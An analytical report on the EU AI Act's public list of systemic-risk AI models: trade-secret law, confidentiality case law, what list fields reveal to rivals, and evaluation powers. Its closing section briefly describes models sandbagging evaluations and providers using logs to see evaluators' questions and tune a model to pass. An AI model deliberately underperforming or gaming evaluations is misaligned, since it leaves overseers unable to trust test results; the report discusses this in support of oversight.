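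Once a provider puts weights on a public website, anyone in the field can readily get them, so they no longer meet the first condition for a trade secret. The same applies to anything people can read from the files, such as the number of parameters and the architecture. The provider cannot reverse this by deleting the page. According to the Directive's preamble, a holder cannot return to the earlier situation after public disclosure.

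A licence does not restore secrecy either. Some providers let people download weights on condition that they do not use them for certain purposes, but the information is still public. If copyright covers the weights, which is disputed, the provider can sue anyone who copies them in breach of the licence. Otherwise, the provider may have only a contract with the first person who downloaded them, and someone who got a copy from that person is not a party to that contract.

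A provider that shares a model's weights only with a closed group of research teams, under confidentiality agreements, may well keep its trade secret, at least until a team lets the weights leak. Meta released its first LLaMA model in a similar way in February 2023, and the weights were circulating on the internet within about a week. A company can still take legal action against whoever leaked its files, but the law gives it little help against everyone else once the information is public.

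Published weights do not reveal which documents the provider used for training, how it filtered them, what it paid for them or how many training runs failed. A provider of an open model can therefore still object to disclosing its training data. Releasing one model also does not end the protection of secrets about the provider's closed models.

### Does "without prejudice" give secrecy priority?

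If a provider tells the European Commission that a detail the Commission plans to publish is a trade secret, the Commission must apply a clause under which its duty to publish is "without prejudice to the need to observe and protect" such secrets. Lawyers can interpret this clause in two ways.

The clause in Article 52(6) may give secrecy priority, as "without prejudice to" normally does in EU drafting. On this reading, the Commission must leave out any detail that is a real trade secret, however useful it would be to the public. The phrase "observe and protect" supports this reading because it is stronger than "take into account". The article also has no exception for an overriding public interest, although EU legislators have included one in other laws.

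Alternatively, the clause may only require the Commission to examine each claim and weigh it against the purpose of the list. On this view, "in accordance with Union and national law" brings in the limits those laws place on secrecy, including the Directive's allowance for disclosure by EU institutions. Agence Europe's *National authorities must weigh up interests related to preserving professional secrecy* describes two similar judgments about financial supervision, in which the Court of Justice held that authorities must weigh a person's interest in access against the interest in confidentiality.

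No court seems to have interpreted this clause of Article 52(6). The nearest guidance comes from judgments about medicines, public contracts, credit scores and online advertising.

#### PTC Therapeutics: the company has to explain the harm

The American company PTC Therapeutics gave the European Medicines Agency a clinical study report to get a medicine authorised. When someone requested the report under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents, the agency decided to release it with some redactions. PTC argued in court that the entire report should be presumed confidential. In January 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected PTC's appeal (C-175/18 P) and a similar one about a veterinary medicine.

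According to Reed Smith's *No presumption of confidentiality in documents submitted* (2020), a company that resists publication or an institution that refuses access must explain specifically how access could actually undermine the company's commercial interests. Allen & Overy's *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents* adds that the risk must be concrete and reasonably foreseeable. The judges were not persuaded by the argument that a mixture of published and unpublished data was confidential because it might give a competitor a "roadmap" to a rival product.

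AI companies often make the roadmap argument, and it can be valid, because a particular combination of public facts can be a trade secret under the Directive. But after this judgment, a provider would have to show what the combination would let a competitor do that it could not do already.

Medicines companies arguably started from a stronger position than AI developers. Article 39(3) of the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Legal framework*, requires states to protect the undisclosed test data they demand before approving new medicines and farm chemicals, except where disclosure is necessary to protect the public. The article does not mention software.

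#### Antea Polska: the authority has to check

In *Antea Polska* (C-54/21), a Polish water authority had awarded a contract for environmental planning in river basins. Antea Polska, a losing bidder, wanted to see material that its competitors had marked as secret, including their references, staff and plans for doing the work. The Court of Justice ruled in November 2022, and both companies and transparency campaigners can cite the judgment to support their positions.

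Companies can point out that the Court refused to limit confidentiality to trade secrets. A national law may not force an authority to disclose everything outside that definition, because other information may also deserve protection. Campaigners can cite the same ruling because it requires the authority to make a bidder justify any claim of secrecy. Where the authority rightly withholds details, it must still give the losing bidder the essential content, for instance in a neutral summary.

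That duty to summarise exists because a losing bidder needs enough information to challenge the award in court. A reader of the AI list usually has no such claim, so the duty may not apply there. The Commission could still choose to provide summaries.

#### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: no blanket exclusion

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract that would have cost about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a credit risk. EU data protection law gave her a right to meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, but Dun & Bradstreet said that providing it would expose its trade secrets.

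In February 2025, the Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, and might not be necessary. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

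The customer had a personal right that the Charter protects, but nobody has such a right to read a list of AI models. The judgment is therefore better evidence of who should weigh disclosure against secrecy than of which should prevail. Under the judgment, the company doesn't make that decision, and under Article 52(6) the Commission and then the EU courts are the natural bodies to make it.

#### Amazon: a law can require confidential information to be public

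The Commission designated Amazon's store as a very large online platform in April 2023. The DSA Observatory's *An early win for the transparency measures of the DSA* (2024) explains two resulting duties that Amazon particularly disliked. Amazon had to let users opt out of personalised recommendations and publish an archive of its advertising. The archive shows each advertisement, who was behind it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached.

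Amazon asked the General Court to annul the designation and to suspend these duties in the meantime. In September 2023 the court's president suspended the duty to publish the archive, though Amazon still had to compile it. The Commission appealed, and in March 2024 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice overturned the suspension (C-639/23 P(R)) because the Commission had been unable to respond to some of Amazon's arguments, as IEU Monitoring (2024) reports. He then decided the matter himself and refused to suspend that duty.

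In the order on BAILII, the judge nevertheless accepted that Amazon's case raised serious legal questions and that publication would cause serious and irreparable harm. Once business secrets are public, nobody can identify everyone who has read them, so nobody can calculate the damages. Amazon lost only on the balance of interests. Digital Watch's *Court order requires Amazon to publicly disclose advertising data under DSA* reports that the judge gave more weight to avoiding delay to the DSA's objectives.

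The General Court dismissed the main action in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (T-367/23) on 19 November 2025. It agreed that the archive might reveal confidential information and therefore interfered with the right to private life, which in EU law extends to business activities. But it found the interference justified by the need to protect consumers. By Amazon's own account, advertising brought in only 7% of its revenue. The archive left out the information Amazon considered most sensitive, how successful each advertisement had been, and the advertisements were public anyway. Amazon also had no evidence that the archive would drive advertisers away.

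Amazon has appealed (Tar, 2026, *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*). The Commission has also challenged the ruling, even though it won, in what Peers (2026, *Digital Services Act*) calls a cross-appeal. In that case, C-47/26 P, the Commission mainly argues that the judges should not have let Amazon contest these parts of the DSA in a case about the company's designation (MLex, 2026, *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission*). Both challenges were pending in May 2026, and such appeals usually take more than a year.

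The judgment shows that EU legislation can require companies to publish confidential information if there is a good enough reason and the requirement is limited. It gives less support to a Commission official who wants to publish similar information on the AI list. The DSA itself specifies what goes into the advertising archive, whereas Article 52(6) does not specify what an entry contains and adds a secrecy clause. If a provider asked for a suspension, the 2024 order would help it establish irreparable harm, and the secrecy clause would help it when the judge weighed the interests.

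#### Which reading is better

All these judgments rest on other laws, but under each of them a company cannot protect a document from disclosure just by marking it "confidential". The same should be true under Article 52(6), whatever "without prejudice" means. The two readings of that phrase lead to different results only when a provider has proved that something is a trade secret and the public still has a strong interest in knowing it.

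In that case, giving secrecy priority seems the better reading. Regulation 1049/2001 protects commercial interests "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure", and the legislators could have copied those words into Article 52(6) but did not. The argument for weighing secrecy against the public interest is stronger for confidential business information that is not a trade secret, because the Bank Austria test already requires a judgment about whether the interest in secrecy deserves protection.

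The case law also gives providers a chance to object to disclosure, which Article 52(6) does not. In *AKZO Chemie* (53/85), the Court of Justice held in 1986 that the Commission must give a company the chance to go to court before disclosing documents that the company says contain business secrets. That case concerned disclosure to a competitor who had complained, but the reasoning applies at least as well to publication on the internet. The Commission would therefore be wise to show providers the sensitive parts of a planned entry and to give reasons if it overrules their objections.

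### What an outsider can do about a missing list

A researcher or company that wants the list can request documents, complain to the Ombudsman or, in theory, sue, though none of these options is quick.

#### Requesting documents

Under Regulation 1049/2001, any EU citizen or resident, and any company registered in the EU, can request documents the Commission holds, without giving a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can extend this by another 15. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider and then go to the General Court or the Ombudsman. If the Commission misses the deadline for answering the request to reconsider, its silence counts as a refusal.

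The Regulation covers only existing documents, so an applicant cannot use it to make the Commission write the list. The best document to request is the working list that the AI Office must have used for its requests for information in August 2026. Because that file may have a different name, it would be safer to request any document that names systemic-risk models or their providers.

The Commission could refuse disclosure, most obviously to protect commercial interests, including intellectual property, but also to protect inspections, investigations and audits. It could also withhold internal documents on matters it has not yet decided, if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making. An overriding public interest can defeat each of these exceptions, but applicants rarely succeed with a general appeal to transparency. The Commission must also consider releasing part of a document.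 It would struggle to justify blacking out the name of a model that its provider advertises, unless the name would reveal something about an investigation.

The type of file determines how closely the Commission must examine each document. In *Verein für Konsumenteninformation v Commission*, an Austrian consumer group wanted the file on the same banking cartel that led to the Bank Austria case. The Commission refused to release any of it because reviewing the documents would be too much work. The court ruled in 2005 that the Commission had to show it had considered all conceivable options. Later judgments allowed the Commission to presume that whole categories of documents are confidential, such as its files on cartels and mergers. It may well claim the same presumption for its files on AI models. A one-page list of names would be a poor candidate for that presumption because officials can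 review it quickly.

A request for documents can take more than two months. On 5 December 2025, a researcher asked the AI Office through the website AsktheEU for lists of the people and organisations that had helped draft the Code of Practice, among other things. The Commission extended its deadline to 29 January 2026 and missed it. On 10 February it proposed limiting his request to 15 documents. He objected that the limit had no basis in law and sent a revised request, and the Commission eventually sent him files in three batches. His request covered hundreds of documents, so a request for a single list ought to go faster.

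#### Complaining to the Ombudsman

The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Complaining is free and complainants do not have to be personally affected, so this is the easiest way to challenge the absence of the list itself. They must first raise the matter with the Commission. The Ombudsman could ask why there is no list and recommend a date for one, but cannot order the Commission to publish anything.

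The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2024) concerns an earlier dispute over an April 2023 request for documents on the AI Act. The Commission did not answer the request until the Ombudsman stepped in. In August 2023 it identified 14 documents, released ten in full or in large part, and withheld all or part of the other four, mainly to protect international relations. After a second complaint, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2024 and asked to see the four documents. The Commission settled the case that November.

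#### Suing for failure to act

Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU allows a court to declare that an institution has unlawfully failed to act. The claimant must first call on the institution to act. If the institution has not defined its position within two months, the claimant has another two months to sue.

Most outsiders would lack standing, because a private claimant has to show that the missing act would have been addressed to it or would have concerned it directly and individually. The list is addressed to nobody, and even the company in Lyon is in the same position as every other company that modifies models. A provider might have standing if its own model were missing, but few providers would sue to have a model listed.

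Member states, the Parliament and the Council do not have to show any such interest. Sweden used this route when the Commission failed to adopt criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones, and won in December 2015 (T-521/14). The law in that case set a deadline of 13 December 2013, which the Commission had missed. Article 52(6) has no deadline, so a government would have to persuade the judges that the Commission had taken unreasonably long. The Commission could also publish a short list of names before the hearing, which would leave the court with little to decide but would satisfy a government that mainly wanted the names.

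## What would each item in a list entry reveal to competitors?

To keep an item off the list, a provider has to show that the item is secret and that publishing it would do harm. A model's trade name does not meet that test once the model is on sale, but its exact training compute may well meet it. The table gives a rough answer for eight fields that an entry could contain. It assumes a closed model (one whose weights outsiders cannot download) that is already available to customers in the EU.

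| Field | Already public? | Who could use it | Would the law protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider name | Yes | Customers, complainants | No |
| Model name | Yes | Customers, modifiers | No |
| Date of classification | The market date is, but earlier dates usually aren't | Watchdogs, rivals timing a provider's work | Possibly, for dates before release |
| Route into the category | Rarely | Modifiers, researchers | Probably not |
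| Training compute | Rarely | Modifiers, rivals | Probably, if exact |
| Releases that share a pre-training run | Partly | Customers, security researchers, rivals | Sometimes |
| Reasons for a designation | No | Researchers, other providers | In part |
| Contested or withdrawn status | No | Modifiers, rivals' sales staff | Possibly while contested, probably not after withdrawal |

### Names, dates and routes

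Competitors would learn almost nothing from the provider's name. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page already lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is relevant only to providers of systemic-risk models, so xAI presumably expects to have one. But the signatories include some small companies and do not include Meta, so the page doesn't show which companies have systemic-risk models.

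Competitors would learn something new from a listing mainly when the provider is obscure. They would learn that the company could pay for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $14 million at the chip prices used for the Lyon company's training run. If a contractor trained the model, the entry need not name the contractor.

The provider itself has to publish the model's name. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to give the provider's name, the name of each version it covers and the date each version reached the EU market. The provider must put the summary on its website by that date. Providers of older models have longer, but customers already know those models' names. An internal code name for a training run could be more sensitive, but the Commission has no reason to publish it.

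Dates need more care because some would reveal a provider's development schedule. A model that qualifies by compute enters the category when its training passes 10^25 FLOP, which can be months before release. If an entry gave 1 March as the date of classification and 1 September as the date of release, a rival would know that the provider needed six months to finish training, adapt the model and test it, and could plan its own launches around that. The date the Commission added the entry would reveal none of this. For a designated model, the date of the decision is also harmless, and it marks the start of the provider's duties, at least where the provider had not simply failed to notify.

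Listing how a model entered the category would reveal a little. "Qualified by compute" means that training took more than 10^25 FLOP, unless the model is a modified version of someone else's. "Designated" can mean that the provider reached frontier capabilities with less compute than its competitors, who would then learn that a more efficient method exists. They could probably suspect this already from the model's price and test results, and they would still have to find the method.

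### How much companies already disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has the best evidence on the more technical fields. "Foundation model" means roughly what the AI Act calls a general-purpose model. The index scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover how a company built its flagship model, the model itself, and how people use it. Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public sources with the help of an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond to the scores.

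The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI each got 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

The size of the fall is unreliable. Fifty-five of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and some had become stricter. Fourteen companies had submitted reports the year before, and companies that submit reports tend to score higher. Still, some of the decline is real. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that training its model took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but in 2025 it gave no figure for its new model.

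Compute and data are among the subjects companies disclose least about. On average, the companies satisfied 26% of the compute indicators and 15% of those on the properties of the training data. Nine of the 13 companies disclosed who supplied their computing power. Five disclosed how much data they used: Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer. Only IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run.

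Neither of those models is likely to be a systemic-risk model by compute. IBM's cost figures are for a model with eight billion parameters, which would need to be trained on about 200 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Writer reported spending about $6 million on compute, enough for roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP at the prices above. So no company in the index disclosed this figure for a model clearly above the threshold. Wan and colleagues also note that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclose the least about it.

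For some open models, withholding the compute figure hardly matters. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta release the weights of their flagship models and disclose the amount of training data, so anyone can estimate the compute. For closed models, the index is good evidence that the figure is not generally known, but poor evidence that it is valuable, because a company may withhold it only because nothing requires disclosure. The researchers suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure about data and that companies may see compute as a competitive advantage. They also take the huge differences between companies as a sign that openness is largely a choice. That argument is weaker for frontier models, whose providers have more to lose than IBM does with a small model.

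### What a rival can calculate from training compute

The usual estimate, C ≈ 6 × N × D, connects training compute with the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. A rival who knows C and can guess N therefore gets the amount of data:

D ≈ C / (6 × N)

Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient test because Meta has published the number of tokens it was trained on. Suppose Meta had kept the design secret and the Commission had published the training compute, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. From the model's speed and price, a rival might guess that it had between 200 and 800 billion parameters. The formula would then give between 8 and 32 trillion training tokens, a fourfold range that includes the true number, 15.6 trillion. If the Commission had published only a band, from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the same guess would give between 2 and 83 trillion tokens, roughly a fortyfold range.

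The published figure could also be off by up to 30%, the margin providers are allowed. Even a rival who knew that the model had exactly 405 billion parameters could only estimate that it was trained on 11 to 20 trillion tokens.

Other errors could be larger. The Commission's figure covers the main training run, later training and the generation of synthetic data. If the last two took a third of the total compute, the rival would overestimate the data in the main run by half. For a mixture-of-experts model, the rival also has to guess the number of active parameters, which outsiders can easily get wrong by a factor of ten. D counts repeated text each time the model is trained on it, so it can be larger than the dataset.

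From the answer, the rival would learn roughly how much data a successful competitor used for a model of a given size, which might save it some experiments, but not which data the competitor chose, how it filtered them or in what order it used them. Knowing the compute also helps to estimate the cost. At the same chip prices, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $53 million, while the band corresponds to costs from $14 million to $139 million. A large customer negotiating a discount might find the $53 million estimate useful.

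Compute reveals more when combined with other information. The summary of training content gives the amount of text as one of three broad ranges, the highest of which starts at 10 trillion tokens. If a provider reports that range and the Commission publishes 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the model probably has fewer than about 630 billion parameters (active ones, for a mixture-of-experts model). Companies that build on a model, some of which are also competitors, can get a range for its total parameters from the Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form*. If that range is 100 to 500 billion and the model uses all its parameters for each token, they can estimate the training data at between 13 and 63 trillion tokens.

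The Form is a useful precedent for giving different readers different levels of precision. The AI Office can request the compute to two significant figures and national authorities can get its order of magnitude, but downstream companies get no figure. National authorities have to keep what they receive confidential, so the Form doesn't show that a band would be safe to publish. However, anyone who knows that a model qualified by compute already knows that the figure is above 10^25, so a band from 10^25 to 10^26 would reveal only that it isn't among the very largest.

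A compute band hides a model well only if several models fall within it. In mid-2025, when few models were above 10^26 FLOP, a label of "10^26 to 10^27" would have revealed a good deal about a model, but Epoch AI expects the number of such models to grow rapidly.

A wide band puts downstream modifiers at a disadvantage, because they have to use the fixed limit of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if they cannot work out a third of the original model's compute. The table shows what different degrees of precision would mean for a model with Llama 3.1's numbers. The third column assumes that the rival knows the model's number of parameters.

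| What the list gives | What a rival knows about compute | Training data the rival would infer | Largest modification without a provider's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Qualified by compute" | Above 10^25 | More than 4 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | The same, with an upper limit | 4 to 41 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 | A narrower band | 12 to 41 trillion | 10^25 FLOP |
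| 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25 | 11 to 20 trillion | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

The full tenfold band doesn't help a modifier, because a third of its lower end is the same as the fixed limit. If the Commission let modifiers rely on the lower end of a band, splitting the band at 3 × 10^25 FLOP would triple the limit for this model. A company in Lyon that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP would then have no duties as a provider, whereas under the fixed limit it would have all the duties for a systemic-risk model. The rival would still be unsure of the amount of data by a factor of more than three. For most closed models, the split band looks better than either the exact figure or the full tenfold band.

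The exact compute figure for a closed model is probably a trade secret, as long as the provider has guarded it. Outside estimates don't change that, because they are too rough to make the figure generally known. A provider would have more trouble objecting to a range, such as "between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26", because it would have to explain what competitors could do with the range that they couldn't already do with a benchmark table and a price list.

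### Which releases share a training run

A list that followed the European Commission's definition of a model would put all of a provider's products from one pre-training run under one entry. If the Munich company's Isar 1 and Isar 2 shared an entry and Isar 2.1 had its own, a rival would learn that the big improvement in April came from further training on an existing base. The rival could put more of its own effort into such training. It would also know that the company had not brought a new base model to market between January and September, and might suspect a failed run.

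The sales department in Munich would also worry that customers who paid more for Isar 2 as a new generation might feel misled when they saw it listed as a version of the old one. That would embarrass the company, but a company's interest in letting customers believe something untrue deserves little protection.

Outsiders have good reasons to want to know which products share a base. A weakness that researchers find in one may also exist in the others, so a hospital using Isar 2 should know if someone has broken into Isar 1. Attackers could also use the connection to choose what to try next.

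Providers already have to disclose part of this. If a new model is a modified version of one already on the EU market, its summary of training content must name the earlier model. The European Commission also lets the summary for a later version cover only the additional data, if it refers clearly to the original. Under the Code, companies that build on a model receive the names of its public versions. In the index, seven of the 13 companies disclosed which models their flagship derived from, although that indicator also covers a "teacher" model from another company.

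The connection between two products may still be undisclosed if both were built from a base model that the provider never sold. Neither product is obviously a modification of the other, so the provider may argue that it need not mention the connection in its public summaries. If it has also kept the connection from customers, or told them only under a duty of confidentiality, the connection may be a trade secret. Its value would lie mostly in what it shows about the provider's research, and would shrink as soon as the next base model came out.

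The Commission could avoid the problem by listing each product name on a separate line, without grouping them. The company in Lyon would still find the status of the exact product it uses, but readers would lose the count of distinct models and the warning about shared weaknesses. Each line should give the date that name joined the list, not the date of classification, because a shared classification date would show that two products belong together.

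### A model that nobody has heard of

The case for secrecy is strongest for unfinished models. If an entry appeared as soon as the provider notified the European Commission, which can happen before training starts, competitors would learn about the model months before its launch.

Suppose the Munich company begins a run on 1 March and expects it to take 10^26 FLOP. A rival believes that the company has 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, and that they will run at 40% of their peak. Together they perform 2 × 10^19 operations per second:

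10^26 / (2 × 10^19) = 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 58 days

The rival can expect training to finish around the end of April. It could bring forward its own release, cut its prices just before the new model's launch or try to hire away the developer's engineers during the run. Customers might stop buying the current model and wait for the new one. If the run failed, outsiders would notice that no model was released.

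The number of chips is the weak point in this calculation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers, including OpenAI, use for research, training and running their models. Those totals limit how large a single run can be, but they don't show how much capacity a company has assigned to that run. A rival could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would shift the estimated end date by weeks or months.

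An unannounced training run would very likely count as a trade secret. It would also pass the test for professional secrecy, since few people know about it and early disclosure could do serious damage. Nine of the 13 companies in the index published a roadmap for upcoming models, features or products, and Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth while it was still in training. But companies choose what to put in a roadmap and when to publish it, and they can leave out the size of a run or a project that may fail.

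Downstream companies lose nothing if a model is listed only once it is released. The delay does hurt people who want early warning, such as safety researchers and national authorities without access to the Commission's file. Their interest matters because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. But a public entry seems a clumsy way to warn them, since it would reveal that a model exists but not whether anyone has contained it properly.

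Models that a provider uses only internally are more difficult, because an entry delayed until release might never appear. Some of these models already count as being on the market. For those, the Commission could postpone the entry for a fixed period and then require the provider to show that the reasons for secrecy still apply. It could also list such a model under a neutral label, such as "internal model used for customer support". The public would then know that the model is in use but not what it is called, though rivals could often guess the company.

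### Reasons and disputes

A full decision to designate a model could contain some of the provider's most sensitive numbers, such as the model's parameter count and number of users. Usage is especially well hidden, and Wan and colleagues found that no company published detailed usage statistics for its flagship model. If the Commission designated a model for its reach and gave the exact number of business customers, competitors and investors would learn the provider's position in the European market.

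A short reason would give away much less. "More than 10,000 registered business users" confirms only that the model meets the presumption in the Act. "Advanced capabilities in cybersecurity" is also fairly harmless if the provider has published test results. But if the AI Office discovered the capability in its own confidential tests, attackers might learn from even the short version which model to try. Short reasons also leave outsiders unable to judge whether the Commission treats similar models alike. Publishing an edited version of the decision later would partly solve that problem.

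Listing a model's status as contested could embarrass its provider. A provider that disputes its classification will usually argue that its model is not among the most advanced, while its advertising may claim the opposite. Rivals could quote that argument to customers. The provider can argue that the dispute is confidential until the Commission decides, and that readers would draw unfair conclusions from a procedure it is entitled to use.

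Readers gain little from a note that a classification is under dispute, because the provider's duties continue in the meantime. The note would, however, tell a company modifying the model that the status might change, which matters if it is planning an expensive training run. The Commission could publish only the outcome. If the provider takes the case to the General Court, the dispute mostly stops being secret, because the court publishes a notice of new actions.

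When the Commission removes a model from the category, modifiers need to know the date immediately because their limit may fall by a factor of a hundred. The provider may dislike the implication that its model has fallen behind the frontier, but benchmark tables will already have shown this. The arguments and test results behind the decision can stay confidential. If the Commission accepts a provider's arguments before release, the model should never have appeared on the list, and a "withdrawn" entry would only reveal a product that no one knew about.

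### How long the secrets stay valuable

Nobody seems to have measured how long a compute figure or a training schedule remains useful to competitors, and the available evidence is indirect. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities in October 2026 and matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If competitors can match a capability in about half a year, the secrets behind it are probably worth much less after that.

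However, the gap measures capabilities, and a competitor can reach the same level by a different method. The original company's method may still be cheaper, and its details still worth stealing. The gap also covers only one field, cybersecurity.

Compute figures probably become outdated faster than methods. The largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, so a rival can learn little from a year-old figure about what the provider is doing now, though the figure still has some historical interest. The courts' usual five-year limit on confidentiality seems far too long for such figures, but perhaps about right for details of a filtering technique that a company still uses.

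### Delays and withheld entries

Publishing a model's exact compute a year after release would do most providers little harm. It would let researchers check estimates and see whether the threshold still makes sense. Developers who modify models would benefit less, because many of them want to work with a model in its first months. Until the exact figure was published, they would need an approximate range or a private answer from the provider.

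Delaying the whole entry is much worse for readers once a model is on sale, because people who modify the model could apply the wrong limit. The delay would also protect almost nothing, since the model's name is already public.

If the Commission decides it has to leave something out, it could say so on the list, for example with "training compute withheld as a trade secret, review in June 2027". This would reveal only that the provider objected and the Commission agreed. Readers would know the omission was deliberate, and someone who needed the figure could ask for it or challenge the decision.

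A note that an entire entry is missing is more revealing, because very few companies train models of this size. If "one unreleased model withheld" appeared a week after a company opened a new data centre, reporters would quickly link the model to that company. The Commission could reduce the risk by publishing the number of withheld models only twice a year, or as a range such as "fewer than five". Readers would then know that the list was incomplete, but could not tell whether a particular rumoured model had been left out.

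## What does the Commission see in confidence, and how is it protected?

The Commission can find out almost everything about the models on the list, even if the list itself gives only their names. It can ask a provider how it built a model, read the provider's own safety tests and, in an evaluation, examine the weights. Confidentiality rules cover this material, but a public fact does not become secret because a provider includes it in a confidential file. For example, the Commission can still publish the name of a model on sale.

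### What providers supply

The table shows what the Commission can receive about a systemic-risk model. The deadlines for frameworks, model reports and incident reports come from the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter, so they apply to companies that signed it.

| Material | Sensitive content | When the Commission gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Design choices, data sources, training compute | On request |
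| Safety framework | How the company decides whether a risk is acceptable | Within five business days of the company adopting it |
| Model report | Dangerous capabilities, test results, safeguards | Usually by the day the model reaches the EU market |
| Serious incident report | What went wrong and why | Two to 15 days after the company learns of the incident, depending on the harm |
| Answers to information requests | Anything needed to assess compliance | By the deadline in the request |
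| Access for an evaluation | Source code, weights, hosting infrastructure | By the deadline in the Commission's decision |

Under the European Commission's *Article 53* text, a provider must keep its technical documentation up to date but has to hand it over only if the AI Office or a national authority asks. The Commission may therefore know little about a model that has been on sale for years. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, the documentation must cover at least the model's architecture, number of parameters, training time and energy use. The provider must also explain where its data came from, how it selected and cleaned them, and why it made its main design choices. Rivals would probably value these explanations most, because they could use them to avoid some failed experiments. For a systemic-risk model, the provider must also include its evaluation results and describe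 its adversarial testing.

Companies can use the Code's *Model Documentation Form* for much of this. In the version the European Commission published with the Code, the recommended length is only 20 words for the architecture and 100 for the design. As with training compute, the AI Office can get a more precise parameter count than national authorities. A rival who stole a completed form would learn the model's size, compute and general design, but could not rebuild the model from it. Companies that signed the Code's transparency chapter must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, so the Commission can still request a 2026 compute figure in 2035.

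Model reports are sensitive in a different way, because they would interest attackers as much as competitors. A report may describe which attacks got past a model's safeguards, or how much help the model gave with a dangerous task. Signatories send these reports without being asked, and redact them only where national security laws require it.

The Commission can ask providers for more information under Article 91 of the AI Act, which the AI Office used for its requests in August 2026. A request may cover existing documentation or any other information needed to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis, the purpose, exactly what information is wanted, the deadline and the possible fines for misleading answers. The scientific panel can also prompt a request if it shows that it needs the information for its work. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains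 responsible for any errors.

### Access to the model itself

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can check whether a provider complies with the Act if the answers to its information requests are insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, without having to show that documents were not enough. In its response *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA Europe argued that access to a model should always be a last resort, but Article 92 supports that only for compliance checks.

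The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The Commission first adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. Access may include:

- an application programming interface (API), through which software sends the model questions and receives its answers;
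- the source code and the weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system while the model is running;
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

An API shows only how a model responds to prompts. That is a problem if the model "sandbags", meaning it deliberately does badly on a test. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) gives the example of METR, an independent evaluator that tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. METR warned that its set-up was not robust to sandbagging and that it lacked information it needed to interpret the results. Evaluators with access to the weights can examine the model's internal calculations, or train it a little further to see whether a hidden ability appears.

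BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the Commission to drop third-party access to weights. It objected that evaluators could retrain the model and use it for something else. But retraining is a legitimate test, because it shows what someone who stole the weights could make the model do. BSA's argument that evaluators can work in a secure environment controlled by the developer is stronger. The Regulation gives the Commission access to weights but does not require providers to send it a copy.

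The final text does not say whose infrastructure the Commission may access. A provider may rent its servers from a cloud company and have no right to let officials in, and thousands of other firms may host an open model. BSA had asked the Commission to limit infrastructure access to equipment that the provider owns or controls. The final text also requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which is a weaker standard than "necessary and proportionate". PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that the business association AI & Partners had proposed the stronger wording.

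#### Switching off the logs

The Commission can also tell a provider to disable logging of the Commission's use of the model, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Companies normally log who uses their systems and how. During an evaluation, the provider could use those logs to see which questions the officials were asking and adjust the model to pass. Uuk welcomed the power for this reason.

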